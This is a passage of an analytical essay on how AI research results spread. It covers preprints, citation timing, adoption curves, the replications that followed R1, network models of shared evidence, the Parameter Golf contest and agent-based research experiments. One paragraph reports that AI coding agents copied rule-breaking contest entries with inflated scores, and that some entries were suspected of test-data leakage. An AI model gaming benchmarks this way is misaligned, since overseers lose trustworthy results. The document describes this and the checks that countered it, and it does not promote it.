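| Adoption | Share of new entries or papers that use the method | Groups that publish nothing |
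| Citation | Date of the first citing paper | Use without citation, and citation without use |

A result can spread widely without passing peer review. Mishkin, Tabb and Matas (2020), who argue for posting papers before conferences have reviewed them, give the example of SqueezeNet, a compact network for recognising images. It was already widely used and had more than 100 citations when ICLR rejected it for limited novelty. By 2020 it had almost 3,000 citations but had still never appeared at a conference or in a journal.

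SiLU is an activation function, the formula that each unit of a neural network applies to its input. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel posted it in June 2016, but ICLR rejected it and hardly anyone noticed. In 2017 a group at Google Brain proposed the same function under the name Swish, and it became popular. The main software libraries later adopted the original name because the preprint's date showed who had been first. A study that timed the function's spread from the 2016 preprint would find a much longer delay than one that started with Swish.

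### Posting

Most AI preprints appear on arXiv, a free online archive that puts papers up within days. Sutton and Gong (2017) searched the archive for 82,427 papers from 63 selective computer-science conferences. In 2007, about 1 per cent of the papers were on arXiv. By 2017 the share was 23 per cent overall and over 60 per cent in machine learning. These are slight underestimates, because the search counted only identical titles.

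A paper posted online after a conference has accepted it doesn't spread much sooner than the conference version, so Sutton and Gong also checked which papers were posted before the conference's decision. Of the 427 papers at ICML 2017, 278 were on the archive, and 204, almost half of all the conference's papers, had been posted before the decision. At ACL, a language conference that made authors declare their preprints, 9 per cent of papers had been posted before the decision.

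That count is now old, and the best recent evidence comes from interviews. For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on AI, human-computer interaction, or both. Five posted all their papers and two had never posted any. Nine described posting as a norm in their field. One language researcher used to wait for acceptance but now posts earlier, because ACL has dropped a rule that kept authors from publicising papers around the time of submission. The sample is too small to show what share of papers now appear early, but the interviewees could explain why authors post. One had waited almost two years after acceptance for an article to appear online.

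Mishkin and colleagues simulated how long publication takes for a paper with a 20 per cent chance of acceptance at each submission. Such a paper needs five attempts on average, or 15 to 30 months at three to six months per attempt. After each rejection in the simulation, a rival may submit the same idea and be accepted first. Waits for real papers vary more because stronger papers are more likely to be accepted early, and some weak ones may never be accepted. Even acceptance on the first attempt takes months, while a preprint takes days to appear.

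When papers can be posted almost instantly, the remaining delay is in reading them. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) counted 33,396 new AI preprints in 2019, more than 90 a day. Nobody can read that many, so authors compete to be noticed. Thirteen of the 15 people Zhou and colleagues interviewed gave visibility as a reason for posting, and one posts before a conference so that his paper doesn't come out on the same day as all the others. Mishkin and colleagues cite a finding that papers posted before acceptance get 65 per cent more citations in the following year than papers posted after it. Early posting may cause some of that difference, but confident or well-known groups may also be more likely to post early.

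### The time to a first citation

In the same 2020 study of AI preprints, Tang and colleagues found that preprints from 2000–2007 received their first citation after about 1.5 years on average, and those from 2008–2013 after about one year. For 2019, the average was 0.22 years (about 11 weeks) for papers that had also appeared at a conference or in a journal and 0.12 years (about 6 weeks) for those that had not.

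Much of this fall may be an artefact of when Tang and colleagues collected their data. They did so on 6 February 2020, when a paper from 1 January 2019 had had 13 months to attract a citation and one from 31 December had had five weeks. The 2019 average therefore includes only papers that were cited quickly and leaves out any that took 18 months, a delay that was ordinary in the early 2000s.

A rough calculation of the cut-off's effect assumes that authors post papers evenly through 2019 and that delays follow an exponential distribution, in which an uncited paper is equally likely to get its first citation in any coming week. If the true average delay were still 1.5 years, the papers with a citation by 6 February 2020 would show an average of only about 0.33 years, or four months. The cut-off alone could therefore produce most of the drop, but not quite all of it, because the reported averages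 are lower still. On the same assumptions, an observed average of 0.22 years corresponds to a true average of about 0.35 years, which would be a real and large improvement on the early 2000s. A different distribution would give a different answer, so the calculation can't establish how much faster citation became.

The cut-off may also explain the gap between the two 2019 figures. Papers without a published version include many from the last weeks of the year, which had not had time to be published or cited late. The study is also inconsistent about dates. Its introduction gives roughly 0.2 years for 2014–2019. If that is right, the cut-off explains less, because a paper from 2015 had at least four years to collect a citation.

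Even a correct citation delay would combine the time a reader takes to use the result with the time before the reader's own paper appears. If citing authors start to post preprints instead of waiting for a conference, the delay shrinks by months even though nobody is reading or working faster. The average also leaves out uncited papers, and in most years about 30 per cent of preprints had no citation after three years.

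### The adoption curve

Adoption is closer to what the three views disagree about. The standard description is an S-shaped curve. Few groups use a new method at first, then many take it up in a short time, and the last few come slowly. The simplest version assumes that groups pick up the method from one another, so that the share of users, *s*, grows fastest when there are plenty of users to copy from and plenty of non-users left to do the copying:

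d*s*/d*t* = *r* × *s* × (1 − *s*)

Here *r* is the growth rate. The solution is the logistic curve,

*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *t*₀ is the date on which half the groups use the method. Along this curve the odds, *s*/(1 − *s*), grow by a constant factor of e^*r* in each unit of time. At 10 per cent the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90 per cent they are 9 to 1, which is 81 times higher. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so going from 10 to 90 per cent takes 4.39/*r*.

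If that rise takes four weeks, *r* is about 1.1 a week and the odds triple every week. The share goes from 10 per cent to 25, 50, 75 and then 90. If the rise takes two years, *r* is about 2.2 a year, or 0.04 a week.

The formula assumes a fixed set of groups that all eventually adopt the method. If only 60 per cent can afford it, the curve levels off at 60 per cent, and 4.39/*r* is the time it takes to rise from 6 to 54 per cent. An S-shaped curve also doesn't prove that groups copied one another. The total would follow much the same curve if they all read the same announcement and took different lengths of time to act on it, with most near the average.

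### ImageNet after 2012

After a deep neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest, most entrants in 2013 used deep networks, and by 2014 almost all did. Deep networks therefore spread from a small minority of entrants to nearly all of them in about two years, which implies an *r* of at least 2.2 a year.

The true speed may have been higher, because the contest took place once a year. A team that switched in November 2012 could not show it until the next autumn. The share of entries using the new method can also rise without any team switching, if newcomers use it and teams that use the old one stop entering.

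The change took longer outside the contest. In Koch and Peterson's count, the number of papers on other methods stayed roughly constant, so many researchers had not switched. Still, deep networks were not the dominant method in 2012, and contestants adopted them within two years. This is evidence against the expectation that a crowd is slow to adopt methods other than its dominant one, at least when the new method wins by ten points.

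### AlphaFold 2

With ImageNet, entrants could read how the winning network worked soon after the contest. AlphaFold 2 shows how fast a result can spread without that information. DeepMind presented the protein program at the CASP contest in late 2020 but did not publish the full method or the code until July 2021. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics still came close to reproducing it within seven months. Their program, RoseTTAFold, came from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington.

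Seven months is quick for copying a program from an outline, but that was the fastest group's time, and Baker's laboratory was one of the strongest in the field. The first success also comes sooner when more groups try. Suppose ten groups work independently, and each group's time to success is exponentially distributed with a mean of five years. The first success then takes six months on average, because the expected wait for the first of *n* such groups is the individual mean divided by *n*. A large crowd can therefore produce a fast first replication even if a typical group is slow, so the date of the first copy is weak evidence of when most groups could have made one.

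### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward for success, but it didn't publish the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Within months, several other laboratories had their own reasoning models. The best known is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 with open weights and a paper on its training.

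DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1-preview came out in September 2024. Its researchers had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 earlier that year, so those four months reflect both copying and parallel work that had already begun.

The algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how it works. For each question the model writes 16 answers. A simple program gives each answer a reward, mainly for being correct. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to each answer's advantage:

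advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1 while the other 12 score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. It is therefore important to choose questions of the right difficulty, and DeepSeek had not released the ones it used.

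*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the replications that followed R1's release. According to the survey, DeepSeek did not release its training data or its settings for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. DeepSeek also kept private the 800,000 examples it used to distill R1 into small models.

In most replications, groups either distilled R1 into a smaller model, using questions they had collected, or ran reinforcement learning themselves. The table gives some of the scores that Zhang and colleagues collected on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest. The contest has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The last column shows the score of DeepSeek's own model of the same size, trained the same way.

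| Project | Parameters | Route | Score (%) | DeepSeek's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 32 billion | Distillation from R1 | 72.7 | 72.6 |
| Light-R1 | 32 billion | Distillation from R1 | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| OpenThoughts | 32 billion | Distillation from R1 | 68.0 | 72.6 |
| OpenThoughts | 7 billion | Distillation from R1 | 31.3 | 55.5 |
| Open-R1 | 7 billion | Distillation from R1 | 36.7 | 55.5 |
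| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 48.1 | 47.0 |
| DAPO | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 50.0 | 47.0 |
| VAPO | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 60.4 | 47.0 |

Other groups matched or beat DeepSeek's small models at 32 billion parameters in about three months. At 7 billion, groups that distilled from R1 were far behind DeepSeek's model. None of the reinforcement-learning replications in the survey used a model larger than 32 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for any one word. So other groups reproduced DeepSeek's recipe at small scale, but they did not reproduce R1.

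One project, Skywork-OR1, came near R1's score of 79.8 per cent, reaching 79.7 with 32 billion parameters. But it began from DeepSeek's distilled model, which already scored 72.6. Many of the other projects also relied on R1, for their starting point or their training data. These results show fast reuse of a published model, which is much weaker confirmation than a result from a group that had built everything itself.

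The cheapest replications had more modest goals. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao et al., 2025) describes TinyZero, a Berkeley project that trained a 3-billion-parameter model for less than $30. The model began to correct its own mistakes on arithmetic and logic puzzles, as R1 does on harder problems. A group at Fudan University wrote a working version of GRPO in about 300 lines of code.

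Reported scores varied with who measured them. Ji and colleagues say that the OpenThoughts model of 32 billion parameters outperformed DeepSeek's model on MATH500, another mathematics benchmark, after training on 14 per cent as much data. In the scores that Zhang and colleagues collected, the OpenThoughts model had 90.6 and DeepSeek's had 94.3. Projects tested their models under different conditions, and later re-tests of papers like these bear on whether the reported gains are real.

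### What speeds spread up and what slows it down

Open weights helped most in the R1 case. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, which anyone with the downloaded model could produce. Some copying is unplanned. Guo and colleagues report that web pages in the training data for R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. They say they didn't deliberately add such text in the final phase of that training.

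Knowing that something is possible also helps other groups do it, even without any details. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first one had. The 2012 ImageNet result and o1-preview raised laboratories' estimates of their own chances of success, and AlphaFold 2 did the same for biologists. Epoch AI says results also spread when researchers gossip or change companies. Both probably matter a good deal, but they leave few public traces, so nobody can say how much they shortened the four-month gap between o1-preview and R1.

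The evidence on social media is just as limited, and most of it is researchers' own impressions. One researcher told Zhou and colleagues in an interview that the constant promotion of new papers made him afraid of missing out. He said groups like his used to spend a year on a good problem and now look for quick ones. If this is common, social media speeds up the spread of results partly by changing which results researchers try to get.

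Missing details slow the spread of results. R1 is an unusually clear example because a fuller version of its paper later supplied many of them. In it, Guo and colleagues report that they trained R1-Zero, the version made by reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. After step 8,200 they doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and the model's accuracy jumped. A group working from the shorter version would not have known to do this.

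Another setting, the clip ratio, limits how far one training step can change the probability of a word. Guo and colleagues say a low value damages performance, and that they set it to 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. The survey by Zhang and colleagues, written before that version of the R1 paper, says the DAPO team found that sampled answers were becoming nearly identical and raised the upper limit to prevent this. The DAPO team had to work out for itself something DeepSeek's engineers may already have known.

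The need for compute slows the next step. At one byte per parameter, R1 takes up 671 gigabytes, and a typical data-centre chip of the time held 80, so a laboratory needed nine chips just to load the model. A model of 32 billion parameters fits on one. This probably explains why the replications stopped at that size, as the third view would lead one to expect.

Companies can also hold results back. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategically important. That is longer than the time from o1-preview to R1. But a company that waits may lose the credit. One researcher told Zhou and colleagues that industrial laboratories invest too much in their work to accept a conference rejecting it while a rival publishes first. DeepSeek released its model and the outline of its method immediately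 but held back many of the settings until later.

### When two groups find the same thing

When so many people read the same preprints, several will have the same next idea. Another person Zhou and colleagues interviewed remembered two very similar papers that went up two days apart. Neither group could have copied the other in that time, but if one had waited for a conference's decision before posting, it would have looked as if it had copied the other.

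Conferences deal with this by treating papers published within a set period as concurrent. Under ICLR's 2025 reviewer guide, authors did not have to compare their method with work published in the four months before the deadline. The guide also excused them for not knowing about papers that existed only as preprints.

The four-month rule protects a student whose year of work appears a week after someone else's, but it is poorly suited to methods that spread fastest. If adoption goes from 10 to 90 per cent in four weeks, almost every group could be using a method before authors have any duty to mention it. Most of the R1 replications would also count as concurrent with one another, although the groups were plainly reading each other's work and sharing data. Four months is a reasonable guess at how long a careful group needs to run a fair comparison, but it has little to do with how long it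 takes to hear about a paper.

### Data that would measure spread

Citation delay is the easiest of these measures to repair. Instead of averaging the delays of papers that already have a citation, a study could measure the share of each year's papers that had one within, say, 180 days, leaving out papers less than 180 days old. Another method, which medical researchers use when a trial ends with some patients still alive, includes the recent papers too. For each month, it calculates the share of uncited papers that remain uncited, then multiplies these shares together. If 1,000 papers have no citation at the start of a month and 100 get one during it, 90 per cent remain uncited. If only 600 of the remaining 900 are old enough to follow for another month and 120 of them get a citation, 80 per cent of those 600 remain uncited. The estimated share still uncited after two months is 0.9 × 0.8,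 or 72 per cent. Recent papers count only for the months in which they could be observed, so they don't pull the average delay down.

Measuring adoption requires data that hardly anyone collects. A study would need a list of the groups working on a benchmark, including those that never publish, and a record of when each one first read about a method, ran it, got it to work and used it in an entry. It would also have to include groups that tried the method and gave up. Dated changes to shared code and download records for open-weight models could supply some of this data. Contests with public, dated entries, such as Parameter Golf, a recent contest in training small language models, come closest to having all of it in one place.

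Outsiders don't know when a company laboratory first got a result, so they have to measure its spread from the public release. The lag they measure is shorter than the real one by however long the company kept the result private. A study of reasoning models, for example, has to start in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, but OpenAI must already have known for some time that the method worked.

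## Whether sharing results during a race speeds progress

When groups share results during a race, each can build on what the others have found, but they may all try the same thing. Whether sharing speeds progress depends on which effect is larger. A race in which nobody shares results gives a baseline for comparison.

Suppose each of *n* groups has a probability *p* of solving a problem within a year, and one group's success or failure has no bearing on another's. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

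1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each group independently has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent with 50 groups, 87 per cent with 100 and 98 per cent with 200. A large enough crowd will therefore almost certainly solve a problem that each group has little chance of solving alone. Each extra group adds less than the one before. The second 50 groups add 23 percentage points, and the next 100 add only 11.

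Groups that read the same preprints and start from the same code tend to fail together, which lowers these figures. Suppose all the groups use one approach, which has a 20 per cent chance of being sound. If it is sound, each group has a 10 per cent chance of success, and if it isn't, no group can succeed. Each group's overall chance is still 2 per cent, but the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 20 per cent, however many join. If 100 groups instead split equally among five such approaches, each with an independent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one group succeeds rises to 62 per cent.

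Sharing also lets groups combine partial results, which this arithmetic leaves out. Suppose a solution has two parts, and each group has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one. A group working alone has a 1 per cent chance of finding both, so the chance that at least one of 100 isolated groups finds the whole solution is 63 per cent. If the groups post each part as they find it, the two parts can come from different groups, and success is almost certain.

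### Rewarding only the first finder

The prize also affects how groups divide among approaches. Suppose ten groups can each choose method A, which has a 60 per cent chance of working, or method B, which has a 40 per cent chance. If a method works, every group using it succeeds, and whichever group happens to finish first takes the whole prize.

If all ten groups choose A, the more promising method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 60 per cent. Each group then has only a 6 per cent chance of winning the prize, while a group that switched to B would have an 18 per cent chance, because it would have no rivals whenever A failed. Groups gain by switching until seven use A and three use B, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 76 per cent. One group on B would have been enough to reach 76 per cent, so competition for the prize leads two more groups to choose B than are needed.

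The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens studied how rewards affect the way scientists divide their labour. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Kevin Zollman, 2007) reports their conclusion that science's existing way of giving credit serves its aims best. That system gives most of the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, so an ambitious scientist has a reason to leave a crowded method for a less promising one.

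That reasoning works best for all-or-nothing discoveries. On a leaderboard, a group can take first place by copying the leader's code and adding a small improvement. A group that switches to method B gives up this route, and if B works, its rivals can copy that too. A prize for the best score therefore gives groups less reason to spread out across methods than a prize for a single discovery, especially when all the code is public.

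### Zollman's model

Zollman asked how much scientists should know about one another's results. He begins with four medical researchers who must choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two try it.

Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both trials happen to go slightly against it. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the probability of getting two in this case is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. When all four researchers hear both results, their estimates of the probability that the new treatment is better fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. They all now think it is probably worse, so nobody tries it again, and work on the old treatment can't reveal the mistake.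 If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

The full model, which Zollman took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, repeats this process on a computer.

1. The new method is in fact better, but the agents don't know this. Each starts with a random belief about it.
2. Each agent uses whichever method it currently thinks is better.
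3. Each agent sees its own results and those of the agents it is connected to, and updates its belief by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 until all of them use the old method or all are more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better.

Zollman ran this simulation 10,000 times for each of several networks. Agents settled on the better method more often in a cycle, where each sees only its two neighbours' results, than in a complete network, where everyone sees everything. Agents in the complete network settled much faster, but an unlucky run of results reached all of them at once and could lead them all to abandon the better method. In the cycle, such a run reached only a few agents, and the others kept testing. Among networks of six agents, the share of possible connections that existed predicted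 success better than any other common measure of a network's shape.

Sharing does harm only when the new method is better. When the old one is better, the agents always end up with it, and they do so sooner with more connections.

In a race for a benchmark record, groups often learn even less than Zollman's agents do, because they see which method a rival chose but not the runs in which that method failed. The survey *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) describes what can happen when people see only each other's choices. People take turns to draw three marbles from a bag and announce which colour they think is more common in it. You draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you all announced red. You know that the first of them must have drawn mostly red, which alone outweighs or cancels your own draw, so you announce red too. Everyone after you reasons the same way,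 and nobody learns that you drew mostly blue. Listening to the others helps each person but makes the group as a whole do worse.

### Search with many possible designs

Zollman's model has only two methods, but someone building a neural network makes many choices that affect one another, such as its depth, its width and how fast it learns. David Lazer and Allan Friedman modelled this kind of problem in 2007. Each agent has a design made up of many choices. In every round, it copies the best of its neighbours' designs if that design beats its own. Otherwise it tests a small change to its own design.

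An agent can reach a design that no small change improves, even though a very different design would score higher. When all the agents can see each other's work, they soon copy the same good design and get stuck on it. When good designs spread slowly, agents explore more alternatives before settling on one. Lazer and Friedman found that well-connected networks did better in the short run and poorly connected ones did better in the long run. In such models, a crowd can do better if each agent copies a randomly chosen design that scores higher than its own, instead of the best one, because more designs survive.

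### When limiting communication helps

Both models suggest that a field could benefit if its groups saw only some of each other's results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with other settings and found that the benefit mostly disappeared. In Zollman's version, the old method succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. With ten agents making 1,000 attempts each per round, raising the new method's success rate to 51 per cent shrank the cycle's advantage to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5 per cent eliminated the advantage.

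Larger crowds had the same effect. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network settled on the better method in 99.12 per cent of runs and the cycle in all of them. The complete network averaged 20 rounds and the cycle 1,977. Waiting almost a hundred times as long to gain less than one percentage point of reliability would rarely be worthwhile. In a 2016 preprint of the paper, Rosenstock and colleagues called reduced communication "a robustly poor recommendation".

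Sparse networks helped only when the methods were nearly equal, there were few agents, and data was scarce. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) fits this pattern. Its simulations of fixed networks gave agents ten attempts per round, and the agents agreed on the wrong answer only in the complete network and only on harder problems.

Popular benchmarks meet the first of these conditions, because rival methods are often nearly equal (a difference of 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 is ten pictures). They seem to fail the second, because hundreds of groups compare the methods. Having so many groups should make full sharing safe, but the simulations assume that every agent collects fresh evidence in every round. A hundred groups that download the leader's code and never test the alternative add no evidence about it, so the effective size of the crowd may be quite small for this purpose.

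Rosenstock and colleagues also suggest that it would be better to have some agents keep testing an unpopular method, or to demand more data before dropping one, than to rely on secrecy. They reran a related model in which agents sometimes try the method they think is worse. The cycle outperformed the complete network when agents did this 5 per cent of the time, but the complete network did better at 35 per cent. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Zollman found that either limited information or extreme starting beliefs, which make agents stubborn, could preserve a useful variety of methods for a while, but with both together the agents never agreed.

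### Experiments with people

In a study reported in 2015, Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani compared disclosure rules in a real contest. More than 700 programmers signed up through TopCoder, a site for coding competitions, and had two weeks to solve a problem in computational biology. Boudreau and Lakhani randomly assigned them to different rules. Under one rule, entrants could see and reuse one another's code during the contest, and under another, the code stayed private until the end.

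Sharing during the contest reduced participation and effort, presumably because entrants expected rivals to use their work. It still produced better scores, as Donoho would expect, and led entrants to try fewer kinds of solution, as Koch and Peterson would expect. The contest lasted only two weeks and covered one problem, so the immediate benefit of reuse was easier to detect than any later harm from dropping other approaches.

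In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the effect of networks by running 256 online games in which groups of 16 people searched a hidden map for the places with the highest payoffs. Each player could see what three others had found. Mason and Watts arranged these links so that information spread through the group quickly in some games and slowly in others. Groups with fast networks did better, even though the map had the features that were supposed to favour slow ones.

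Other experiments suggest that fewer connections can help. Rosenstock and colleagues mention a 2008 study by Mason, Jones and Goldstone in which less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches. In his survey, Zollman describes an experiment by Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson in which people made smaller errors when they had mostly local links and a few distant ones than when everyone was linked to everyone else. He concludes that whether more connections help or hurt depends on the problem. Small laboratory groups are also a poor guide to what a thousand people will do in an open contest lasting several weeks.

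### Parameter Golf

OpenAI ran such a contest, called Parameter Golf, in 2026. Entrants built the best language model they could within 16 megabytes, including the training code. The model had to train within ten minutes on eight H100s, a type of data-centre chip. OpenAI's terms set the dates as 18 March to 30 April and required entrants to publish their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Entrants submitted through GitHub, a site for sharing code, so rivals could read and copy each entry as soon as it appeared.

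Entries were scored in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. A model needs one bit to encode a piece of text it gave a probability of one half, and two bits if it gave a probability of one quarter, so better predictions produce a lower score. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244, which means it could compress a million bytes of text to about 153,000. The best verified entry before the deadline scored 1.058, or about 132,000 bytes.

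OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 1,000 participants and 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, although the official dates span just over six. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), the fullest analysis, covers 2,037 submissions from the official period and divides the contest into three phases. The amounts and shares gained in the table are calculated from its scores.

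| Phase | Best score at start and end | Gain | Share of total gain | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–23 March | 1.2244 to 1.1194 | 0.105 | 63% | Better scoring procedure, smaller stored numbers |
| 23 March–22 April | 1.1194 to 1.064 | 0.055 | 33% | Larger vocabulary, layers used more than once |
| 23–30 April | 1.064 to 1.058 | 0.006 | 4% | Adapting the model during the test, mixing in older statistical models |

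Runpod, which supplied the chips, reports a similar pattern in *OpenAI Parameter Golf*. The score fell to 1.1228 within five days and to 1.0565 by the end, so 61 per cent of the improvement came in the first five days. The final score probably belongs to an entry that Paudel and Sheshappanavar list at 1.057. That entry arrived on 1 May, and OpenAI accepted it.

The fast start is weaker evidence for sharing than it looks, because OpenAI deliberately chose a simple starting model. One early gain, which a single experienced engineer might have found in a day, came from changing how entrants scored their models. The original procedure cut the test text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so a model had to predict the beginning of each block with almost no context. A sliding window gave each scored token 960 earlier tokens as context. That lowered the score by 0.032, almost a third of the first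 phase's gain, without changing the model.

A stronger argument for sharing is that the final score needed many separate improvements, which makes it a larger version of the two-part problem from the start of this section. Individual techniques rarely lowered the score by more than 1 per cent, and it takes about 15 successive reductions of that size to reach the total fall of 13.6 per cent. No entrant had to find all of them, because the best entries were public. One early record, submission 60, combined gains from at least two earlier submissions and then added changes that made a deeper model work, according to OpenAI.

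Parameter Golf is also relevant to the view that compute determines the speed of progress. Every final model had ten minutes to train on the same chips, so larger training runs can't explain the improvement. Entrants could still use different amounts of compute for experiments beforehand. Runpod reports that participants used $249,550 of free computing credit, and some may have paid for more. The contest shows that a crowd can greatly improve small models with a fixed amount of training compute, though the same methods might matter less in large ones.

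### What the entrants copied

Good ideas spread within days. By the end of the first phase, nearly 90 per cent of entries used some form of quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. Using six bits per parameter instead of eight freed about four megabytes, enough for a larger network. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found this six-bit format in 968 submissions. As in the ImageNet contest, newcomers may account for much of this spread, so the figures don't measure how quickly individual entrants changed their minds.

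To estimate what each technique contributed, Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the average scores of entries with and without it. They did this for all 1,430 entries with usable scores, then for the 429 that scored below 1.10. A positive number in the table means entries with the technique did better.

| Technique | Submissions using it | Difference, all entries | Difference, strong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
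| GPTQ (careful rounding of parameters after training) | 664 | +0.155 | Slightly negative |
| Depth recurrence (running some layers more than once) | 405 | +0.079 | Slightly negative |
| Brotli (a file-compression program) | 310 | +0.149 | Slightly negative |
| Gated DeltaNet (a replacement for the transformer's attention step) | 50 | +0.076 | +0.025 to +0.032 |
| N-gram backoff (predicting from counts of short sequences) | 28 | +0.180 | +0.080 |

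The large differences in the third column mostly reflect timing. GPTQ became standard in strong entries, so the column compares those entries with weak early ones. Among strong entries, GPTQ's advantage disappears, but this doesn't prove it was useless. Nearly all the best entries used some version of the same core, so there are few good entries without GPTQ to compare them with.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar single out n-gram backoff as the clearest exception, but its result is doubtful. All the strong entries scored below 1.10, so those with n-gram backoff must have averaged below 1.02 for their average to be 0.080 lower than that of the others. The best score OpenAI verified was 1.058, so much of the apparent advantage must come from unverified scores.

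Invalid ideas spread through the same public entries. Most entrants mentioned using AI coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision. OpenAI found that when an entry broke the rules and got an unusually good score, other entrants' agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. At times hundreds of entries arrived in a day, more than staff could read, so OpenAI built a program to flag suspicious ones for human review. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 entries with scores below 0.9 because they suspected test data had leaked into them.

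Unlike Zollman's agents, which can abandon a good method after bad luck, these agents pursued bad methods after results that wrongly looked successful. OpenAI reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard, and a new record had to beat the old one by a fixed margin with strong statistical evidence, according to Runpod's *OpenAI's Parameter Golf* (2026). Rosenstock and colleagues prefer this kind of standard to secrecy. These checks protected the official record, but entrants still lost the time they had spent on invalid ideas.

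Entrants did not all settle on one design. Among the 429 strong entries, Paudel and Sheshappanavar found 222 different combinations of the 12 most common techniques, and the most popular combination appeared in only 6 per cent of entries. Most of these were variations on a transformer, so the variety was largely within one family of methods. OpenAI also ran a separate track for unusual ideas that didn't need to set a record. Half the entries on that leaderboard beat the starting model, and the best reached 1.12, about where the main contest had stood after five days. A separate track gives entrants a reason to try something different while everyone's results stay public.

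No parallel contest kept its entries private, so nobody knows how far the score would have fallen without sharing. Gains would probably have slowed over time with or without sharing, because entrants tend to find the easiest improvements first.

### When the competitors are AI systems

With AI agents, an experimenter can run the missing comparison by restarting the same competitors with different access to information. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on the Parameter Golf task in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*. Their agents started from a public entry that scored 1.0810, then proposed changes, wrote the code and tested it without human help.

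In the main version, ten agents each specialised in one part of the problem, such as the network's design or its tokenizer, which divides text into pieces. They shared a log of each earlier trial's changes, its score and, if it failed, the reason. In another version, the same specialists could see the current best score but not the log. Ning and colleagues also tried ten agents with identical instructions and a single agent working alone. The last column of the table measures how varied each arrangement's proposals were. The figure would be 40 if the proposals fell into 40 equally common kinds of idea.

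| Arrangement | Improvements in 200 trials | Best score | Effective number of kinds of idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with a shared log | 16 | 1.0731 | 135 |
| Ten specialists without it | 3 | 1.0774 | 122 |
| Ten identical agents with a shared log | 10 | 1.0745 | 41 |
| One agent | 14 | 1.0754 | 62 |

The specialists lowered the score more than twice as much with the log as without it. Sharing did not make their proposals less varied, contrary to what Lazer and Friedman's model would suggest. Identical instructions reduced variety far more. Ten copies of one agent proposed a narrower range of ideas than a single agent did in the same number of trials, so a large group of AI systems may produce far fewer different ideas than its size suggests when most of its members use the same model and similar instructions.

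Part of the log's value came from recording failures. Without the log, 61.5 per cent of the specialists' trials hit the evaluation time limit, compared with 19 per cent with it. But the ten identical agents also had a log, and 59 per cent of their trials hit the limit. Seeing past failures seems to have helped only agents with specialised roles, or else chance played a large part. Ning and colleagues ran each arrangement once, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be noise.

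Working in parallel also saved time. Ten specialists completed about 18 trials an hour and the single agent about 2.3, so 200 trials took the specialists roughly 11 hours and the single agent roughly 88. When time is limited, working in parallel can still produce better results even if some trials are wasted on repeated ideas.

Results from Kaggle contests show that access to others' work doesn't help every agent. *CoMind* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on past contests, giving them the public discussions and code that human entrants could have read before the deadline. The paper's own system, also called CoMind, uses separate agents to analyse other people's code, propose ideas and write programs. Its entries beat an average of 66.8 per cent of human competitors over 20 contests, and it did worse without the public material.

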